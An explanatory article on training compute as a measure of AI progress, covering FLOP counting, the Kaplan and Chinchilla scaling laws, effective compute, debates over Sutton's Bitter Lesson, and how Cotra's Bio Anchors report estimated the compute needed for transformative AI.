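# Compute as the measure of AI progress: the 2020–2021 forecasting reports and their legacy

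## Training compute, scaling laws and effective compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since about 2020 it has been the most common measure of AI progress. Forecasters extrapolate it to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability, and governments have written compute thresholds into law. Much of this approach goes back to a few reports published in 2020 and 2021 by staff of Open Philanthropy, an American philanthropic funder, who asked how much compute it would take to train very advanced AI and when someone could afford that much.

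Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving and said in the announcement that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

The best known of the reports is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors* (2020), or Bio Anchors. It uses facts about brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI, which would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra drew on a 2020 report by a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith, on the computing power of the human brain. Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* followed in 2021. The richest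 economies have grown about 2% a year since 1900, and Davidson found it plausible that this rate could be ten times higher by 2100, according to the summary in Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*.

### Operations, parameters and tokens

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. A FLOP count is a total number of operations, although the similar abbreviation FLOPS often means operations per second. Some papers use a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. The word "compute" alone can have a broader meaning, as in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), where it also covers chips, software and data centres.

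A language model is a neural network, in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one widely used dataset, 16.2 billion words made 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 tokens per word. During training, the network predicts each next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. Running the finished model to answer a question or write a page is called inference, and the computation it takes is inference compute.

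### Counting the operations in a training run

For most language models, the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, are enough to estimate training compute. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the forward pass, the network reads tokens and computes its predictions. For every token, the computer multiplies each parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. These two operations per parameter add up to about 2N FLOP per token.

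In the backward pass the computer works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the error. It needs two sets of derivatives for this, one with respect to the parameters and one with respect to the intermediate values that pass between the network's layers. Each set costs about as much as a forward pass, which adds 4N. The total is 6N FLOP per token, and over the whole run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

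*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave this derivation, and the rule is still standard. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11), or roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reports 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. After training, GPT-3 needs only a forward pass to generate each token, which takes about 350 billion FLOP. It would have to generate about 900 billion tokens before its inference compute equalled its training compute.

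The 6ND rule leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the ones before it. For models like GPT-3, the omitted computation is usually less than a tenth of the total. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) counted the operations in more detail for six models and got totals between 0.99 and 1.10 times the 6ND figure.

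In a mixture-of-experts model, N counts only the parameters used for each token. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training on 17 trillion tokens at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting every parameter would give a figure about thirty times as large. Reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained on its own attempts at a task, needs a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) puts the compute at 8N or 10N FLOP per generated token, depending on the method.

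### The 2018 trend

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set the precedent for plotting such counts over time in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (May 2018), better known as "AI and Compute". They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program of 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. The original version gave 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). Doubling every 18 months, as in Moore's law, would have produced about 12-fold growth over the same period. A later addendum extended the series back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012.

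When a paper described its network fully, Amodei and Hernandez counted operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and an assumed utilisation, usually 33%. For AlexNet, which trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, the chip method gives 0.0058 petaflop/s-days and the operation count gives 0.0054. They aimed for accuracy within a factor of two or three, which is good enough for a trend of this size.

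OpenAI chose compute partly for practical reasons. It named algorithms, data and compute as the drivers of AI, and called the first two "difficult to track". That does not show that compute matters more than the others, and an influential advance can use relatively little of it. OpenAI's own appendix lists the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind GPT-3 and nearly every large language model since, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. This is about one nine-hundredth of the estimate for a translation system on the main list.

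Training compute grew mostly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The growth has continued at a somewhat slower pace. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, doubling roughly every five months, and that the largest runs have passed 10^26 FLOP, about three hundred times the compute used to train GPT-3.

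### Scaling laws

A rising compute count would mean little if extra compute did not reliably produce better models. The main early evidence that it does came from Kaplan and colleagues in January 2020. They measured performance by loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

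"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) tested models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that loss fell along a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, so long as neither of the other two was the bottleneck. The trends held over more than six orders of magnitude (an order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten). The shape of the network hardly mattered, and changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect. The returns diminish steeply. With the paper's exponent for compute, 0.050, ten times the compute lowers loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. But the decline was regular, which matters more for forecasting than how large it was.

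Kaplan and colleagues also gave advice on how to divide a compute budget between model size and data, though this advice did not last. They found that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.73, so most of any new compute should go into a larger model and little into more data. Developers roughly followed this advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020 and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion by early 2022, but both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

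Hoffmann and colleagues reopened the question in March 2022 by training over 400 models, most of them larger than Kaplan's. They fitted this formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, which shrinks as the model grows. The third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. The fit gave E = 1.69 and the constants A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

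The formula shows what was wrong with the large models of the time. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. To test their result, Hoffmann and colleagues took a similar compute budget and trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data. Putting both into the formula gives:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
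|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Nearly all of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little data. Chinchilla's improvement in loss carried over to tasks. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%.

The best split of compute between parameters and tokens is the one that minimizes the loss. With C = 6ND fixed, doubling the parameters halves the tokens, and the loss is lowest when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, where a small shift in either direction gains nothing. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters therefore varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Since α and β are close, the exponent is near zero and the ratio barely changes with compute.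 Parameters and tokens should both grow roughly as the square root of compute, at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly parameter adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule length for every run, which made training on less data look worse than it is and biased the result towards larger models. Many of Kaplan's models were also very small.

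The exact constants are less reliable than the general form. For a model of 175 billion parameters, the fitted formula calls for 12 trillion tokens, while the other two methods in the same paper call for about 4 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of the data to refit the formula. For forecasting, extrapolation is a more serious weakness. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further their compute is from that of the fitted data.

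Many developers have since trained small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The rule accounts only for training compute, but a smaller model also takes less compute to run, an advantage that Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out for Chinchilla. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its open model Qwen3-1.7B on 36 trillion tokens, about 21,000 per parameter.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

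Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with a similar amount of training compute because its developers knew more about how to train models. Such improvements can be put on the same scale as compute by plotting capability on the vertical axis against training compute on the horizontal axis. For a given set of methods, capability rises with compute. A better method reaches each level of capability with less compute, which shifts the curve to the left. Algorithmic efficiency measures the size of that shift, so a method that needs a quarter of the compute for the same result is four times as efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also measures the vertical shift, which is the gain in capability for the same amount of compute.

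*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the compute-equivalent gain as the number f(C) such that a new method, using compute C/f(C), matches the old method using C. If f is the same at every scale, the scaling curve shifts left without changing shape, and a single multiplier describes the improvement. Otherwise, the multiplier depends on the scale at which it is measured. The research group Epoch AI warns in a newsletter post on software progress that the old and new curves may well not be parallel, and adds that better training data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress.

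Effective compute takes the simple case and multiplies: physical compute times algorithmic efficiency, relative to the methods of a base year. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods four times as efficient as those of 2020 amounts to 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2020 terms. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which extends Bio Anchors, made this quantity the centre of a model of AI progress. The physical compute in a run is the money spent on it times the number of FLOP that each dollar buys. So for the largest run at any time:

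effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

where "software" is algorithmic efficiency. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a growth rate is the slope of a logarithm over time, so the growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Suppose that in one year efficiency doubles, a dollar buys 1.4 times as many FLOP, and spending on the largest run rises 2.5-fold. These factors multiply, so effective compute grows sevenfold. Their orders of magnitude add, giving 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.85. Percentage increases do not add in this way, since 100%, 40% and 150% sum to 290%, while a sevenfold rise is an increase of 600%. Bengio and colleagues report that training compute has grown fivefold a year and give a range of two- to sixfold for efficiency, so effective compute has been growing 10- to 30-fold a year.

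The sum makes its inputs interchangeable, so a year of research that doubles efficiency counts exactly as much as doubling the budget. Davidson acknowledges that this assumes some amount of compute, perhaps an enormous one, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, and that progress in algorithms "merely" lowers that amount. His framework does not include data as a separate input, and it assumes that human-level AI comes from improving and enlarging existing kinds of system, without a new paradigm.

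## The bitter lesson: the argument that general methods and more computation win

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) argued from the history of AI that general methods that exploit computation eventually far outperform methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award for that work, published the essay ten months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. He called the lesson bitter because most researchers preferred the methods built on human knowledge, which repeatedly did worse.

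The essay gives four examples. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to give their programs a human understanding of the game. Computer Go followed the same course twenty years later, except that the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models that did much more computation beat programs containing knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced the early hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes and kept only a few built-in ideas, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image.

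Sutton attributes the success of general methods to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were fixed, in which case adding their own knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available. Researchers could in principle both add knowledge and develop methods that use more computation, but in practice time spent on one is taken from the other, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up.

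As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. AI researchers have often built their own knowledge of a problem into their programs.
2. This helps in the short term, but progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even hold it back.
3. The breakthroughs came from search and learning, two general methods that keep improving with more computation.
4. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so much more of it keeps becoming available.
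5. The future of AI will resemble its past in these respects.

Therefore, in the long run, general methods that use computation will beat methods that depend on built-in human knowledge.

The fifth premise is implicit in the essay, and Sutton no longer insists on it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton* in September 2025, he called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that need not hold for the next 70 years.

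### From the lesson to a forecast

Even with all five premises granted, the conclusion only ranks two styles of research. It gives no dates, and it would still be true if both styles made slow progress. Someone who wants to forecast AI from compute needs three more premises:

6. Returns are regular, so that each tenfold increase in compute brings a predictable gain.
7. Whatever new ideas AI needs will arrive by the time there is enough compute to use them.
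8. A better method amounts to a saving of compute, and one can estimate its size.

Sutton's essay doesn't support the premise that computation brings regular returns, since it gives no rates and describes a history of plateaus and breakthroughs. Support came later, from the scaling laws and from work on the same games Sutton discussed. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for play was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. (Elo is a rating scale on which a player with a 242-point lead scores about 80% against the weaker player.) Deep Blue's designers had expected about 200 points per tenfold increase when they planned their hardware, so this kind of forecast was already practical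 for chess in the 1990s.

Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in strength among the chess programs but only 49% among the Go programs, where the typical error of the fitted line is about 400 points, as much as a fortyfold change in computing power would produce. Even the chess figure probably overstates the effect of hardware, because algorithms improved over the same decades and a regression on computing power alone attributes some of their effect to hardware. In a 2013 survey summarized in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace estimated that the gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as the gains from hardware in chess, Go and several other fields, which implies that hardware contributed between half and two-thirds of the total. Grace thought her estimates for algorithms were optimistic, since people tend to notice and measure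 the problems on which progress is fast.

The essay offers some support for the claim that ideas arrive once there is enough compute, but it covers this crucial step in half a sentence. Once computers were powerful enough, Sutton writes, "a means was found" to exploit them. That happened in all four of his cases, but he chose them because they were successes, so they cannot show how often no means is found or how long finding one takes. The history of neural networks supports him better. KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), a review of the debate, points out that most of the ideas behind deep learning date from the 1980s and 1990s and that AlexNet differed little from a much older network. Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, was largely a scaled-up version of the backgammon program TD-Gammon, with an innovation in how it searched. In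 these cases the ideas existed before there was enough compute to exploit them. The reverse also happened in Go, where Thompson and colleagues credit a new search algorithm in 2006 with a marked jump in performance.

Sutton gives the least support to the premise that ideas are savings of compute, and his second premise counts against it. If built-in knowledge helps a small system and holds back a large one, its compute-equivalent gain is above one at small scale and below one at large scale, so no single multiplier can describe it. Chess does provide a clear example of a saving. According to one study that Thompson and colleagues cite, a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 personal computer, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second.

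### Replies from Brooks and Nielsen

About a week after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People designed convolution so that a network can recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. He thought that making the network learn this instead would raise the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the architecture and the training procedure, and they put knowledge into the data. Brooks mentions a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red. Collecting more labelled pictures until the network stopped making the mistake would also be a way of building in knowledge.

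Sutton has a fairly good answer on convolution. He had already named it as one of the few things that modern vision networks build in, and it is a general method that works better with more computation. Later networks, such as the Vision Transformer, needed even less built-in structure. They treat an image much as a language model treats text, and they became competitive with more specialized designs once they were large enough. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. This position is much closer to Brooks's, and it means that one cannot cite the bitter lesson as proof that ideas are unimportant.

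Compute forecasts can account for Brooks's example through algorithmic efficiency, which is supposed to measure ideas that save many orders of magnitude of compute. The example does count against anyone who tracks physical compute alone, as do DeepMind's game programs. KDnuggets notes that these programs became stronger and more general from AlphaGo to MuZero while their computing needs fell. MuZero, which was not given the rules of the games, used 20% less computation per search step than its predecessor AlphaZero.

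Brooks also objected that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, and that some computer architects thought the doubling time for computation on a chip was lengthening from one year to twenty. His own lesson was that we should count the total cost of a solution, including the human work. As Thompson and colleagues point out, steady gains in performance require exponential growth in computing power, which means exponential growth in spending if chips stop getting cheaper. So far developers have been willing to pay, and training compute has kept growing about fivefold a year. Sutton attributed the trend to the falling price of computation, but it now depends on budgets as well.

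The scientist and writer Michael Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. It evaluated positions with about 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge of chess and on analysis of games that earlier versions had lost. One rule, about rooks placed behind certain pawns, was critical in the second game of the 1997 match. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, lists similar examples from later systems, including the move patterns in AlphaGo and the specially designed input layers of AlphaZero.

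Sutton can reply that AlphaZero had no hand-made features for judging positions. It started from the rules and taught itself to play better than any person. But it did so twenty years after Deep Blue, and Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly in 1997. He therefore asks how long Sutton's "ultimately" is, since it could be five years or a hundred. This uncertainty makes it harder to choose a research programme, and it is most of the difficulty in predicting when advanced AI will arrive. Sutton expects more computation to arrive in "slightly longer" than a research project takes, but a general method may not win with it until decades later.

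Nielsen also asks why only AI should count as evidence. Nobody trains a neural network to do a pocket calculator's arithmetic, and in factoring large numbers, better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips. Sutton could reply that his lesson is only about AI, but Nielsen suspects that people use "AI" to mean the problems on which older methods struggle. Some scientific problems fall in between. The physicist Kyle Cranmer told Nielsen that standard deep learning is close to hopeless for certain particle physics calculations unless the network has the problem's symmetries built in, and that learning them might take exponentially more data and compute. If so, building in the symmetries saves more as the problem grows, and waiting for cheaper chips would be a mistake.

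### The scaling hypothesis

The release of GPT-3 in 2020 prompted a stronger claim. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen distinguished two views of how AI would advance. The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales well, they can simply train larger and larger networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on everything at once. The weak version, which Branwen attributed to DeepMind, holds that general intelligence needs a series of algorithms that people must still invent one by one, and that compute is valuable mainly for finding them.

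The strong version supplies much of what Sutton's argument lacks. It requires only one big idea, a scalable architecture, which Branwen thought already existed. It also treats later ideas largely as ways to use less compute. Branwen believed that older recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and that the transformer's advantage was mostly efficiency. On the weak version, the date of advanced AI depends on when people make several discoveries, and compute trends are a much poorer guide to when those will happen.

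Branwen's argument for the strong version starts from next-word prediction. A network first learns easy regularities such as spelling and common phrases. The rest is harder to learn, because predicting the next word of a story or a proof can require knowing which characters are still alive or which step follows. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits of uncertainty per character, and reasoned that a model that predicted every text as well as people do would have to understand what they understand. He had long found this unconvincing, because reaching that level might have required more text than exists or an entirely different architecture. GPT-3 changed his mind, and he wrote, "We built the compute, and the algorithms did come".

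GPT-3 was good evidence that the returns to more computation had not yet run out. It was weaker evidence about which abilities would come next, because a steady fall in prediction error does not by itself show when a model will gain particular abilities. Branwen admitted that he knew of nobody who had made a quantitative prediction of where GPT-3's new abilities would appear.

### Sutton's doubts about large language models

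Sutton is less sure than many people that large language models are the bitter lesson's greatest success. He told Patel that they clearly use massive computation, but that they also build in a great deal of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of methods built on human knowledge losing to more general ones. He objects partly because a model trained on text learns what a person would say next, without any signal of whether saying it was a good idea. In reinforcement learning, the reward provides that signal.

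In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton argue that high-quality human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that imitation cannot produce discoveries people have not made. They say future agents should instead learn continually, over long periods, from rewards that come from the world, such as exam results or the measured strength of a material. By 2026 Sutton had co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build such agents. He told Sequoia Capital that language models were both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. He also called training on synthetic data "a big mistake", because a program that generates data is tiny compared with the real world.

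Patel replied that human text may be a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton agreed that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice it has always gone badly because people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. His own paper with Silver describes an apparent counterexample. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated another hundred million by working with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton considers mathematics a special case because its rules are known in advance, while an agent in the physical world has to find out what its actions will do.

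In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, Anna Rogers (2026) argues that the analogy with games was misleading from the start. A Go program can generate any number of games of uniform quality, but people have to write texts. Sutton warned researchers against building in their own knowledge, but his essay did not settle how to regard knowledge that comes from the training data. Rogers argues that larger language models have become more dependent on human knowledge, and that developers who select training data to do well on chosen benchmarks are doing something close to the old practice of writing rules by hand. If she is right, the success of language models is evidence for scaling data and compute together, but little evidence of what compute would achieve alone.

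Other recent work tries to define where the lesson applies. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts that scaling makes knowledge of a subject less useful, but distinguishes relying on such knowledge from specializing a system. Developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

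Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, point to the time a system must wait to find out whether it was right. Most of AI's historic successes had almost instant feedback, as in games and image classification. In science and engineering an answer can take hours or weeks, and they argue that purely data-driven methods could never get enough answers at that pace. If each of AlphaProof's hundred million proofs had taken an hour to check, checking them one after another would have taken about 11,000 years, and 10,000 laboratories working in parallel would still have needed more than a year. More chips would shorten that wait only if they could replace the experiments with accurate simulations or reduce the number of trials.

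## How Bio Anchors estimated the compute needed for transformative AI

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative model", a single model that would amount to transformative AI if people ran many copies of it. The estimate assumed that researchers used the architectures and algorithms of 2020 and had two to five years to work out the design. When someone could afford that compute is a separate calculation, which depends on prices, spending and efficiency.

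Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had also compared computers with brains, predicting when hardware would match the brain's computing power. The obvious objection was that hardware is no use without the right software. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, points out that training partly answers this objection, since it turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write. Cotra counted training compute, and so included at least part of what it takes to produce the software.

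In a 2022 explainer, Epoch AI cited the history of neural networks and the scaling laws as reasons to treat compute as the bottleneck. It also argued that the date when training one giant model becomes affordable is a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive, if that approach would work at all. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build advanced AI, so somebody may find a cheaper way first.

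### From the brain to a model

Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP per second would be enough to do what the brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and relied mostly on what he called the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and a signal crosses each one about 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 events a second, which is then multiplied by the number of operations needed to model each event. Carlsmith found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible.

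His other methods served mainly as checks. One scales up from artificial systems that imitate part of the brain, such as the retina or the visual cortex. Another derives an upper limit from the brain's energy consumption and Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. He only briefly discussed a fourth, based on how much information moves around the brain. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21.

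These figures estimate how much compute would suffice with the right software. They do not depend on neurons performing anything like floating-point operations, and they leave out memory and data-transfer speed, which are often the tighter constraints. In 2020, ten graphics chips at about $10,000 each could together perform 10^15 FLOP per second, but nobody had a program that could use them to do everything a person can, so Cotra also had to consider training.

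Cotra took 10^15 FLOP per second as her central estimate for the brain and raised it tenfold for a transformative model, because she judged the architectures of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than evolved ones. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, had found in a brief comparison that human technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as their natural counterparts. Cotra's tenfold increase gave 10^16 FLOP per subjective second, which is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is the time it takes to read about three or four words, however fast the computer runs.

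Cotra next estimated the model's size. Typical networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter in each forward pass. Judging by how often synapses fire, how fast people read and speak, and how quickly they react, she expected a transformative model to need 0.1 to 10 passes per subjective second. Each parameter would then use 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per subjective second, so a model using 10^16 FLOP per subjective second would have 10^13 to 10^17 parameters. She chose about 3 × 10^14, a little below the middle of that range, because smaller models need less data and developers would try to economize. This is about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3 and close to the number of synapses in the brain.

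### The training formula

Cotra then multiplied the computation per subjective second by the amount of experience the model would need:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

- F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, in FLOP.
- H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience in one data point.
- P is the number of parameters.
- K and α are the constants of a scaling law for data, so that K·P^α is the number of data points the model needs.

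Cotra uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in an example about video games, and the same values can serve for a transformative model. With a horizon of 32,000 subjective seconds, or 8.8 hours, which is the middle of her medium range, the calculation goes as follows:

1. P^α = (3 × 10^14)^0.8 ≈ 3.8 × 10^11
2. Data points: 1,700 × 3.8 × 10^11 ≈ 6.5 × 10^14
3. Subjective seconds of experience: 6.5 × 10^14 × 3.2 × 10^4 ≈ 2 × 10^19
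4. Training compute: 2 × 10^19 × 10^16 = 2 × 10^35 FLOP

The model would go through about 650 billion years of experience, and its training would take more than 600 billion times as much compute as GPT-3's. Cotra's median for medium horizons is 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about a seventh of this result. She drew the uncertain quantities from wide probability distributions, while the calculation here multiplies central values, so the results can differ. A factor of seven is small given how uncertain the inputs are.

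The scaling law for data has since changed. Hoffmann and colleagues' rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would require 6 × 10^15 data points, nine times as many. This raises the estimate, even though Chinchilla made training more efficient, because Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain. If developers should train smaller models on more data, her formula includes only the increase in data.

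### Effective horizon length

The horizon length, H, is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. It is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but might be years for one that learns to run research projects. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and considered everything from one subjective second to several years plausible. The compute estimate is proportional to H, so a one-year horizon requires about 30 million times as much compute as a one-second horizon.

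Cotra's argument for long horizons begins with how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, trained on 400,000 years of play, while professional players train for a few years. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, whether to take over a wide range of jobs or to do the hardest parts of science. She doubted that researchers would soon design such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. She thought they would more likely use meta-learning, in which an ordinary training algorithm searches for a model with its own, better way of learning. Evolution seems to have produced fast learners by selecting over generations lasting months or years, so it might take a similar length of experience to tell which of two models learns better.

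The framework would explain why nobody had yet trained a model to pick up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. Cotra assumed that this would take a model between a bee's brain and a mouse's brain in size, with 3 × 10^9 parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at an optimistic 2020 price for compute, a large sum to spend on a model that plays games.

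There were also reasons to expect shorter horizons. People can often judge at once whether an action will help in the long run, as adults do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth, and a model can learn from such judgements. A model might also learn long chains of reasoning as a series of short steps. Skills learned over short horizons may carry over to longer ones, and whatever else the longer tasks require may be simple enough to learn from a few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 beat human players with a horizon of about two minutes, because it fought well enough to make up for mediocre strategy.

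Training would probably mix several horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. If 1% of the data points had to last a year, the effective horizon would be at least 3.7 days. In another of Cotra's models, a fixed share of the data goes to the skills with the shortest horizon, the same share of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on up to 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

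In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that a horizon of seconds has been ruled out. The evaluation group METR had found that AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were progressing through tasks that take hours, yet the systems were still not advanced enough to be transformative. But METR measures how long a person would need for a task that a model can do, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each data point in training. If a model trained mainly to predict the next token can do tasks that take people hours, that is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer tasks, as the short-horizon hypothesis requires. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks complicates the comparison because it gives feedback less often.

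### The six anchors and their weights

Cotra divided the possible horizons into three ranges, each spanning a factor of 1,000, and treated each range as a separate hypothesis. She added three more hypotheses based on other biological quantities and gave each of the six a probability.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About 1,000 times the computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^27 (10^28 after a correction) | 5% |
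| Short horizon | Brain-like network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
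| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

Epoch AI's explainer swaps the weights for short and long horizons, but Cotra's running totals confirm the figures in the table. When she released the draft in the post *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described her quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

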